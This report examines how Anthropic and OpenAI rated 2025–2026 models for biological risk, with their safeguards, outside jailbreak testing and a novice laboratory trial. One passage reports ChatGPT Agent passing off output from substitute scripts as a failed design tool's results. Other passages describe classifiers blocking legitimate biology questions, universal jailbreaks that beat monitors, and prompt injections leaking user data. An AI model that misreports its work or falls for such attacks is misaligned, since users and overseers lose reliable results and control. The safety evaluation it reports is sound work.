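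Anthropic released Opus 4 on 22 May without having defined ASL-4. This went back on what it had told the public in 2023, but it did not break the policy then in force, because Anthropic had already removed the requirement for a definition. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN 56* (2025) argued that the release showed the danger of relying on voluntary governance.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, later responded to this kind of criticism when Anthropic (2026) rewrote the whole policy. It argued that Anthropic had always been free to revise its commitments, but conceded that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. That impression was part of the policy's value, because outsiders have much less reason to trust a promise that a company can drop when it becomes inconvenient.

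### What counts as robust protection

Anthropic also relaxed its original standard for releasing an ASL-3 model. In 2023, it said it would not release such a model until thorough red teaming found no risk of catastrophe. The 2025 policy required protections that were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. Anthropic interpreted this to mean significantly obstructing the most likely routes to harm, and acknowledged that stricter interpretations were possible.

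Anthropic mainly argued that universal jailbreaks had been widely available and easy to use when it wrote the standard, and that the standard was meant to end that. It also pointed out, correctly, that no safeguard works every time, and a requirement to find no risk might have prevented any release. But Anthropic wrote the standard, chose how to interpret it and judged its own compliance. An outside judge would have been especially useful in interpreting the standard.

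### The change on insiders

On 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard has to stop from stealing model weights. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The new version excludes any employee who has, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote. In the policy, Anthropic argued that the weapons threat it worried about most involves many people getting access to a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely to cause this than theft. It added that relatively few employees could steal the weights.

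There are good reasons to doubt that the change was minor. Anthropic did not say how many employees have this kind of access or which systems count. Criminal hackers often get into a company by taking over an employee's account, so weak protection against insiders can also help outsiders the standard is still supposed to stop. The two-person rule reduces this danger, but it is unclear by how much. A thief could also publish the weights, so a single theft could give many people a model without safeguards.

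Anthropic changed the security standard just before the release, which suggests that it may have had trouble meeting the old one. If it had already found that it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, its policy required it to meet the old standard or use equally strong temporary measures. It may still have complied, for example by temporarily restricting access to the weights more tightly, but it has not published enough to show whether it did.

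The change probably made little difference to the immediate biological risk, since jailbreaking the model would be much easier for an attacker than recruiting an employee. But the same security standard applied to models that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Such models would be worth more to a rival company or a foreign government, so insiders would have stronger reasons to steal them.

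### The case for acting before proof

If Anthropic had waited for proof that Opus 4 was dangerous, it would have had to run larger and slower trials while people were already using the model without ASL-3 protections. Any attacker who benefited in the meantime would have kept what they had learned. If the protections turned out to be unnecessary, Anthropic could switch them off. A precaution makes sense when it is much easier to undo than the harm it might prevent, even if that harm is fairly unlikely.

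The danger from Opus 4 did not look especially unlikely. The planning trial had come close to Anthropic's limit, the model had passed the 80% mark on one virology task, and outside specialists saw a substantial increase in risk. Other evidence, such as the participants' critical errors, suggested less danger but was not strong enough to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

The precaution mainly burdens legitimate biologists, whose work is the most likely to resemble what the classifiers are meant to block. In Anthropic's test of rapid repairs, the share of harmless graduate-level biology questions blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Most questions people ask Claude are much easier to tell from dangerous ones, so the rate in ordinary use was surely far lower. But a researcher who asks graduate-level biology questions all day would find the model very frustrating to use if one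 in five were blocked.

Exemptions help some of these researchers. Anthropic offered them to organisations it already had a relationship with and had vetted, so a large drug company would get one more easily than a student or a small laboratory. Anthropic also reported that the classifiers added a "moderate" amount of computing to each use of the model, but it gave no figure, so outsiders cannot compare the extra computing with the benefit.

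False alarms can also weaken the protections by giving a company a reason to loosen its classifiers. Anthropic had already accepted this trade-off when it chose smaller classifiers and a lower rate of false alarms for the release. Limiting the classifiers to biology also kept costs down, but it left only refusal training and ordinary monitoring to guard against the other weapons.

Later experience suggests that a company can keep the precaution while interfering less with legitimate use. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes how the company retrained the classifiers for a 2026 model to block far fewer harmless biology questions. When the classifiers block a request, a less capable model answers it instead, so a biologist whose harmless question is blocked still gets some help.

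## ChatGPT Agent and OpenAI's first High biological rating

Eight weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent. Launched on 17 July 2025, it was the first model OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that OpenAI had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had also lacked such evidence about o3, which it rated below High in April.

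The threshold for a High rating was vague. Under the framework OpenAI had used since April, a High model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. The full definition, quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, compares the model with the tools available in 2021 and counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice. The blog AI Lab Watch objected that the definition does not say whether the model must help all novices or only a small share, such as one in ten thousand.

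### What ChatGPT Agent added to o3

The model behind ChatGPT Agent belongs to the same family as o3. OpenAI gave it the abilities of its deep research tool and of Operator, an earlier product that uses websites through a browser much as a person does. Agent could also run code in a terminal with limited network access and connect to a user's email and files.

o3 could already search the web, but Agent was better at long searches. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, Agent scored 68.9%, compared with about 50% for both o3 and deep research, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT Agent Is Standing By*. In everyday use the improvement seemed modest. One early user whom Mowshowitz quoted compared Agent to a reasonably good intern, and another complained that it was very slow. Mowshowitz's own serious attempt, a formatting job, failed completely.

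### OpenAI's own tests

On most of OpenAI's biological tests, Agent did about as well as o3:

| Test | ChatGPT Agent's result |
|---|---|
| Long questions on creating a biological threat | Above 20% at all five stages, like o3 with browsing |
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | No better than earlier models, all of which beat the human average of 40% |
| Open-ended ProtocolQA | Best of the models, but below the median expert's 42% |
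| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Above the 63% mark for the 80th percentile of experts, below their 80% consensus |

On ProtocolQA, OpenAI published a higher score at release for o3, which it rated below High, than for ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High. In April, it reported 43% for a helpful-only o3 with browsing, just above the median expert. It later removed more contaminated results, which lowered o3's score, and Agent then ranked first with a score below 42%.

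Experts from Signature Science also tested whether Agent could help design new kinds of biological threat. They found that it summarised published work well but did not help significantly with designs that were new, feasible and dangerous.

OpenAI rated Agent below High in cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, where it again performed much like o3. One hacking result shows how easily a test can miss an ability. In July, Agent failed all 16 unaided attempts at the easier of two simulated network attacks. When OpenAI reran the scenario 30 times for its next system card, Agent solved it once.

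### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio had stronger evidence of a real improvement. Eight members of its AI group used a helpful-only Agent through ChatGPT and found it roughly as capable as o3, except on tasks that benefit from finding and analysing many sources, where it was better.

SecureBio tested ChatGPT Agent on hard questions, which o3 had answered correctly in at most three of ten runs, and control questions, which o3 always got right. Agent did no better than o3 in virology, answering the ten control questions correctly and the 15 hard ones incorrectly.

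The result was different on ten questions from World-Class Biology, a benchmark written by highly experienced biologists. Agent got four right, whereas o3 had averaged 1.5 over ten runs. SecureBio chose questions that mainly required a thorough literature search, with the answer either in one publication or spread across several.

Ten questions is a small sample. If Agent had been no better than o3, with a 15% chance on each question, it would still have got four or more right about one time in 20. SecureBio had also picked questions that o3 usually got wrong, and a different model might do better on those by luck. But Agent did no better than o3 on the hard virology questions, which SecureBio had picked because o3 failed them. That makes it more likely that the improvement came from better searching rather than luck.

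The product apparently changed while SecureBio was testing it. Agent had been working through a long series of searches and calculations, but it began to answer after one short step of reasoning, usually about 15 seconds long. It then scored below o3 on two other sets of ten questions, one on molecular biology and one on practical work with dangerous human pathogens. These scores are weak evidence of what Agent could do when it worked properly. The pathogen questions were among the most relevant to the rating, but OpenAI did not report repeating the test.

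In other exercises, Agent partly completed a computer-based task about acquiring a pathogen and got past an error that had usually stopped earlier models. It was less reliable with specialised software. When it could not run a biological design tool, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's results. o3 had done the same after similar failures.

Two SecureBio virologists, with six and ten years of experience with highly pathogenic viruses, also questioned Agent for about ten hours. They found it better than earlier models at citing publications accurately, including obscure ones. It could also handle a request with many parts in a single conversation, from background knowledge to practical help, which they thought made the path to harm clearer.

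### What seven experts thought about novices

OpenAI had seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity each use a helpful-only Agent for three to five hours, then surveyed them. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. It was close to a specialist at answering questions and troubleshooting, but weaker at carrying out tasks itself, possibly because of technical glitches.

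The experts thought Agent could help people substantially, especially graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience and good judgment. It might reduce days of research to minutes. But an inexperienced user, such as an undergraduate who knew some biology, would still lack the practical skills and judgment to use its advice well. Some of its mistakes could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars.

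These findings fit OpenAI's old Medium rating better than High, since the High threshold concerns people like an undergraduate with some biology. However, the experts also said that the real threat comes from a resourceful novice who is willing to persist. Few novices would keep going for months, but one might be enough. Whether that justifies a High rating depends on what share of novices a model must help to qualify, a question AI Lab Watch raised.

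The survey asked the experts to compare Agent with other models, but OpenAI did not publish their answers. It also had not reported a similar survey for o3, so it is unclear whether the same seven people would have been just as worried about o3 in April.

### The argument from small steps

OpenAI's main argument for the rating was that several recent improvements, each of which might look minor by itself, could together move a model across the High threshold. Its previous models were already "on the cusp" of High, and Agent was slightly better.

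The reasoning is sound. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 points, each new model gains three points, and the company's tests can only detect differences of five points or more. Successive models might score 94, 97, 100 and 103. If the company only asks whether each model is clearly more dangerous than the last, the answer will always be no, even as its models cross the threshold. The company therefore needs to compare each model with a fixed standard.

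But the argument is a good reason to be cautious with any model near the threshold, including o3, and does not show that Agent was the model that crossed it. o3 had also followed a series of improvements, and OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" even before releasing o3.

Statements by Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, raise the same problem. He wrote that in 2024 models may have given people only information they could find by searching, but that this was "definitely not true today" and the risk was "very real" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*). If he was right, this was probably already untrue in April 2025.

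### Why July and not April?

ChatGPT Agent's better searching partly explains the change to a High rating, since it could help someone who doesn't know where to look. But the improvement seems too small to explain the whole change.

OpenAI also changed how it handled uncertainty. In April, it rated o3 below High because the evidence did not show that the model had reached the threshold. In July, it had no such evidence for Agent either, but treated the model as High because it might have reached the threshold. Anthropic has a similar rule for models that it cannot show to be below a threshold. If OpenAI had used its July approach in April, it would have had trouble keeping o3 below High.

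The third difference is that OpenAI's safeguards were ready by July. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), published on 18 June, says the company will not release a High model until it is confident that it has sufficiently reduced the risks. By that date, OpenAI had put early versions of its new safeguards on o3 and other models, and had used the experience to improve its technical systems and "work out the kinks" in its human reviews. The UK AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) did not begin testing the safeguards until May.

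A High rating in April could therefore have delayed o3 for weeks or months, whereas the rating in July was much less disruptive for OpenAI. OpenAI does not say that the prospect of a delay influenced its decision about o3, and there was a reasonable case for rating o3 below High. But the readiness of the safeguards explains the timing of the first High rating better than the test results do.

OpenAI was sensible to try out its safeguards on o3 before its rules required them. But a rating is most useful when a model may be dangerous and the safeguards are not ready, because it would then stop a release. If a company tends to give the rating only once its safeguards are finished, the rating offers little protection before then. Anthropic had reduced this problem by committing to the ASL-3 standard months before it released Opus 4.

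### The same rating for GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, three weeks after Agent, and treated its reasoning version as High too. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) again says that OpenAI lacked definitive evidence, and describes the model as still "on the cusp". This time it says that OpenAI treated the model as High mainly to make sure it was ready for future updates, which might be more capable.

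SecureBio's scores show how little GPT-5 differed from o3 in biology:

| SecureBio test | o3 | GPT-5 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 42.0% | 41.4% | 22.6% |
| Dangerous human pathogens | 58.3% | 53.7% | 30.8% |
| Molecular biology | 49.2% | 48.0% | 32.4% |
| World-Class Biology | 44.1% | 47.6% | – |

OpenAI's own tests produced similar results. o3 was still the best model on the tacit knowledge test, and GPT-5 beat it by only one percentage point on a new set of 156 troubleshooting questions based on unpublished laboratory procedures.

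GPT-5 was therefore about as capable as o3 in biology but got the opposite rating. By then, OpenAI had become more cautious about models near the threshold and had safeguards it could apply to them. GPT-5 had improved too little on o3 for an accumulation of small improvements to explain the change in rating.

Preparing for future models turned out to be a good reason for these protections. In April 2026, SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 outscored all of its human experts on tests of biological knowledge. OpenAI also treated that model as High, according to its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*. By then the company had been running such protections for months, so it did not have to start from scratch with a much more capable model.

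### A case for release that depended on safeguards

OpenAI's official case for releasing earlier models was that they were not capable enough to be rated High, so o3's monitor could have failed without undermining that case. OpenAI could not make the same argument about Agent, so its case depended on the safeguards working. Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that safeguards had become "an operational requirement".

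The framework required OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The company wrote a Safeguards Report and published a summary of it. The Safety Advisory Group used the report to decide that the protections were good enough. AI Lab Watch had criticised this requirement in April because it was very unclear how much assurance would be sufficient. In June, OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke said that the company basically needed "near perfection", according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025).

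OpenAI worked with outside specialists to map how someone might use a model to build a biological weapon. They concluded that an attacker would have to keep questioning the model for weeks or months. Like Anthropic, OpenAI therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks. It also tried to stop experts from getting help with known threats, although the High threshold covers only novices.

OpenAI divided biological content into three classes: help with weapons, which has hardly any legitimate use; detailed practical help that could serve either medicine or a weapon; and general scientific explanation. It trained ChatGPT Agent to refuse the first and to avoid giving actionable detail on the second.

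A fast classifier checks all of Agent's traffic, including users' messages, the model's use of tools and its final answers. It passes anything related to biology to a reasoning model, which decides whether the user may see the answer. OpenAI also scans conversations for misuse, bans offenders and may report extreme cases to the police. It pays selected researchers to look for universal jailbreaks so that it can fix them.

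### How well the safeguards performed

OpenAI tested each layer separately:

| Safeguard | Test material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Difficult prompts from testers with biosafety-related PhDs | 87.9% of answers safe |
| Safety training | High-risk and borderline prompts resembling real use | 96.9% of answers safe |
| Biology classifier | Material representing ordinary traffic | Caught 96% of biological content |
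| Reasoning monitor | Difficult cases, including past jailbreaks | Caught 83.8% of dangerous content |

The training was an improvement on o4-mini's, which produced safe answers to 77.9% and 90.5% of the same two sets of prompts.

No layer is close to perfect, but an attacker has to get past all of them. On the testers' difficult prompts, the trained model still gave a dangerous answer 12.1% of the time. Combining the two filters' separate results suggests that together they would miss about 20% of those answers. A dangerous answer would then reach the user on about 2.4% of prompts, so someone who asked 50 such questions would get roughly one.

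This estimate is rough because it assumes that the layers fail independently. A jailbreak that works on Agent may also get past the monitor, which is itself a language model, and a universal jailbreak could work on all 50 questions. But OpenAI chose test jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed, so the monitor should do better on ordinary attacks.

The monitor also blocks some legitimate work. About a third of what it flagged in the difficult cases was acceptable, which OpenAI tolerated to catch more dangerous content. OpenAI planned to give approved biologists and biodefence researchers a less restricted version.

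OpenAI tested its enforcement by sending two days of its testers' conversations through the normal review process, and staff banned every active tester. But a real attacker might spread questions over several accounts, and OpenAI gives no test results for its measures against that.

### What outside testers found

Sixteen testers with biosafety-related PhDs tried to get weapons-related help from ChatGPT Agent before its release. They made 179 submissions, including 25 in which the model was needlessly cautious. Sixteen submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. For each of these, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

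FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours testing Agent over two weeks and found three weaknesses that let it bypass some of the defences but not all. It warned that the defences relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, so a failure in that monitoring could defeat the whole system. Even so, FAR.AI thought Agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

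The UK AI Security Institute found more serious problems. Over four rounds of testing, it found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of Agent. OpenAI fixed all seven before release, but the institute had not yet tested the updated system when OpenAI published the card. According to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*, this seemed to be the first time a government body had directly helped make a model safer.

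OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how OpenAI let the institute read the monitors' reasoning and turned off account bans, advantages that an attacker would lack. The institute submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses between May and August and concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings, so a real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing one.

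After fixing the seven attacks, OpenAI used the same filters for GPT-5, and the institute found another jailbreak that got past every layer. OpenAI was still fixing this vulnerability when it published the GPT-5 system card. It argued that anyone developing the attack in practice would have triggered numerous warnings and eventually been banned.

### The novice quizzes

OpenAI also tested whether Agent, with its safeguards on, helped novices answer questions about producing a biological weapon. The participants in the main study were contractors with scientific or technical backgrounds outside biology. Each took two one-hour quizzes, one on a toxin and one on a bacterium. They used Agent for one quiz and only search engines and other ordinary resources for the other.

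| Quiz | Without Agent | With Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Toxin | 44.7% ± 4.3 | 50.5% ± 7.9 |
| Bacterium | 37.8% ± 7.4 | 36.9% ± 9.7 |

OpenAI designed the study to detect a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations, and did not find one. On the toxin quiz, an effect of that size would be about 13 points. The observed difference was 5.8 points, and the margins of error allow for anything from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 15. The study is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit, but Agent may still have helped moderately.

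The quizzes cannot show whether the model reached the High level, because participants used the version with safeguards. Anthropic had given novices Claude Opus 4 without safeguards for up to two days, which is a much better way to measure what a model itself can do.

One hour is also much shorter than the weeks or months that OpenAI thought an attacker would need. Yet the company used the quiz results to argue that people were unlikely to collect dangerous information gradually over many sessions, which the study did not test.

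### Risks to the people using Agent

Attackers can also turn an agent against its user if it reads websites and has access to the user's email. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions on a web page, hoping the model will follow them. ChatGPT Agent ignored 95% of irrelevant instructions in a test of its visual browser. But it resisted only 67% of attempts to make it fetch private information and send it elsewhere, compared with 75% for an earlier version of Operator based on o3.

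OpenAI added filters, asked users to confirm important actions and turned off ChatGPT's memory for Agent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which replaced the American AI Safety Institute, still found two new security flaws. Its team could combine these flaws with an attack on the model to take control of the computer systems Agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

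### Praise for the precaution and doubts about security

Teran, writing for NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* for acting without waiting for definitive evidence, publishing a detailed system card and using outside testers. She wrote that the real test would be how the protections performed over the coming months, and asked how well they would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI would catch people misusing the model.

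Mowshowitz, who had harshly criticized the o1 system card, agreed with the decision. He argued that a company should use safeguards once it might need them, without waiting for proof that it does. Transformer also credited OpenAI but pointed out that the public was relying on companies' goodwill. A week earlier, Elon Musk's company xAI had released Grok 4 without publishing any safety information.

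This praise was mostly about protection against misuse by users. OpenAI's framework also requires security controls to keep attackers from stealing a High model, but the company published very little about them. The card's short security section mentions access controls, monitoring, limits on outgoing data and staff who look for insider threats. It largely repeats the description OpenAI gave in June, before it had a High model.

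OpenAI wrote that it had activated the safeguards associated with a High rating, but it did not specifically say that its security met the framework's standard for High. Its security may well have met that standard, but outsiders cannot check because OpenAI gave no figures and described no security tests. Anthropic had at least explained some of its main security controls for Claude Opus 4.

The omission matters because, as with Claude Opus 4, a thief could run the model without the safeguards. OpenAI mentioned this danger when it described its safeguards but did not list theft among the remaining risks.

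## A laboratory trial of whether AI models help novices in biology

When OpenAI and Anthropic rated their models in 2025, neither knew how much a model would help a novice do real laboratory work. Their evidence was written tests, expert opinions and, in Anthropic's case, a trial in which novices wrote plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of the question. The researchers ran it in summer 2025 for Active Site, a research nonprofit, using several of the models whose ratings were in doubt, including o3 and Claude Opus 4.

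### How the trial worked

The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured what the models could do without them.

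Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Three of their five tasks were "core" tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. These stood in for the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus and kept the tasks separate so that they did not form a dangerous procedure together.

Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

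The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, helped fund the trial. But the researchers had registered the main outcome in advance, so a funder had little opportunity to influence the result.

### The results

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
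| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The main outcome was whether people succeeded at all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI models did, compared with five of the 76 without them. The difference was not statistically significant.

The clearest sign that the models helped came from the cell-growing task, in which people with the models succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts. The difference in success rates narrowly missed significance among all participants (P = 0.059), but it was significant among those who attended at least 35 sessions, where 80% of people with the models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without. However, Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing four tasks separately. Even if the models had no effect,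 four independent tests would produce at least one significant result almost a fifth of the time.

The researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models was also ahead at 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step also counts at the earlier ones. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. This suggests a modest benefit, but the finding is not firm because the plausible range, 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect.

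### What the trial could have missed

A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce it. If a result isn't significant, chance is a plausible explanation, but the models may still have had an effect. The trial had only nine successes in total, so chance could have strongly influenced which group did better. One more success in the group with models and one fewer in the other would have put the group with models ahead.

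The 95% confidence interval gives the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. For the main outcome, it runs from a fall of 9.9 percentage points in the success rate to a rise of 6.9. As a ratio, it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models may have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by about 2.6.

Hong and colleagues also calculated how likely the trial was to detect effects of different sizes. If the models had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, raising the rate to about 17%, the chance would have been about 75%.

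The trial was this weak because the tasks were much harder for novices than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, a difference large enough to detect with about 75 people per group.

The trial is good evidence against an effect that large, but it cannot rule out a doubling, which would be serious if it meant twice as many people could make a dangerous virus.

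### Why good test scores did not lead to success in the laboratory

o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts in their own specialties on written questions about troubleshooting experiments, according to a METR (2026) post by one of the trial's senior authors. Yet in the trial, novices who could use o3 whenever they liked did not complete the core tasks significantly more often than those without it.

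Both results can be true because the written tests leave out much of what a novice has to do. An expert writes each test question and includes the details that matter. A novice with a failed experiment may not know which details to give the model, and may not notice when its answer is wrong.

Errors are also more likely to matter in a long procedure. If a model's advice is right 90% of the time and a task depends on ten pieces of advice, all ten will be right only about 35% of the time. Even a model with an excellent test score of 90% would give most people who relied on it throughout the task at least one piece of bad advice.

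Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people who used the models became less convinced that the models helped, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

This partly supports OpenAI's claim that models cannot replace hands-on laboratory skills. But biologists usually learn from a mentor how to grow cells, and more than half of the novices managed it with only the internet. The models also seemed to help most with this task. The models did worst at assembling DNA, which includes a good deal of planning at a computer, and often gave participants incorrect sequences and materials.

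### Bad advice or poor laboratory skills?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) looked more closely at the DNA task. The team, from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, read participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, only 29 people with models used both the right materials and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the 12 who completed the task were 41% of those who had a chance of succeeding. The original analysis compared the 12 with the 56 who had requested the right materials, a success rate of 21%, which made poor laboratory skills look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and used those instead.

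If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who avoided the models' mistakes may also have been better in the laboratory. Still, it suggests that better advice alone could have made a noticeable difference.

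A lack of manual skill would limit how much any chatbot could help, but better models can avoid giving wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

Another objection is that participants did not know how to use the models well. They had four hours of general training, and 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment could be very useful. Hong and colleagues accept that more skilled users might have done better, but note that people who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, though that comparison has a wide margin of error.

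### How realistic was the trial?

Participants could not ask anyone for help or post questions on forums. They had 156 hours in the laboratory, whereas Anthropic's policy assumes an attacker with up to a year. These limits may have made the models look less useful than they would be to a determined attacker, who could keep trying until the advice worked.

Other features made the work easier than a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into a complete project. The trial therefore does not show that the people who succeeded could have built a dangerous virus by themselves. Still, about one novice in 15 completed the core tasks in the supplied laboratory with only the internet for help.

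Critics have also argued that novices are the wrong people to study, because experts know what to ask, can recognise a bad answer and will probably benefit from a better model first. Novices far outnumber experts, but an expert is much more likely to succeed. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support weapons development.

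In a post for METR, the senior author agrees that the trial directly tested only one kind of threat, and calls for trials with experts to begin now. Those will be harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success is hard to define when the goal is to design something new.

### Were the ratings of 2025 false alarms?

The trial suggests that mid-2025 models, including Claude Opus 4, gave the average novice less practical help than many people feared. It also makes OpenAI's decision to rate o3 below High seem more justified than it did in April 2025, when the argument for that rating depended heavily on one written test.

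But the companies could not have known this when they made their decisions. The trial began five weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, and Hong and colleagues published the results almost nine months after that release. The METR post says that the project took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and that companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it.

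Specialists expected the models to help much more than they did. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to forecast the trial's results before they were known. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions.

| Median forecast of success at all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
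|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists made the worst forecasts, although they knew the most about laboratory work. Their errors are a reason for caution about ratings that rely on expert opinion, as the 2025 ratings partly did. The forecasts also show that Anthropic's concern was in line with what informed people believed.

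Most forecasters still saw some danger after seeing the results. Parry and colleagues had asked them how likely people were to cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median answer fell from 0.3% before the results to 0.2% after. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

The precautionary ratings were therefore reasonable, even if the models turn out to have been below the threshold. Anthropic had said only that it could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, and the trial still does not rule out a moderate effect. The METR post also favours building safeguards early, partly because using them helps companies reduce false alarms.

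In August 2026, Anthropic's retrained classifiers for Claude Fable 5 cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85%, while still blocking areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). But false alarms continued, and a researcher reported in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 had refused a question about preparing clinical samples. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, all answered it, and an expert scored the two best answers at 85%. This is only one question, but it shows how a safeguard can inconvenience a legitimate user without keeping the information from anyone else.

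### Biological ratings in late 2026

In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. This went further than its earlier statements that it could not rule out the danger. In another system card that month, it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the same threshold.

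A model reaches Anthropic's higher threshold if it can effectively replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new kinds of weapon. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 fell short, and in November it reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

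Anthropic manages the risk by offering two versions. Everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has biology safeguards, and organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

No one has yet published a repeat of the laboratory trial with models this strong. After learning the 2025 results, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7% of novices with models would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, rising to 11% by 2030. Those forecasts may be too low, because Rodriguez and colleagues have since found that newer models avoid some of the mistakes that held participants back.

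Newer written tests come closer to laboratory work, and models still do poorly on some of them. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real research projects and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. Unlike most novices, an expert could supply such a hint, so these models may be considerably more useful to experts. No comparable laboratory trial appears to have studied experts.

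## Whether capabilities rose faster than the tests could follow

In August 2024 OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low for biological risk, and in July 2025 it treated ChatGPT Agent as High. Some observers think AI improved gradually over those eleven months, so the companies had enough warning to prepare. Others think reasoning models improved faster than companies, governments and outside testers could adapt.

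### The case for gradual progress

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan published *AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known case for gradual progress, on 15 April 2025, the day before OpenAI released o3. They argue that a new ability affects the economy only after companies have built products around it, organisations have changed how they work, and everyone has dealt with the regulations. Each step takes time. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* describes a long causal chain between better AI and its effects on society. If they are right, people will usually see problems early enough to correct them.

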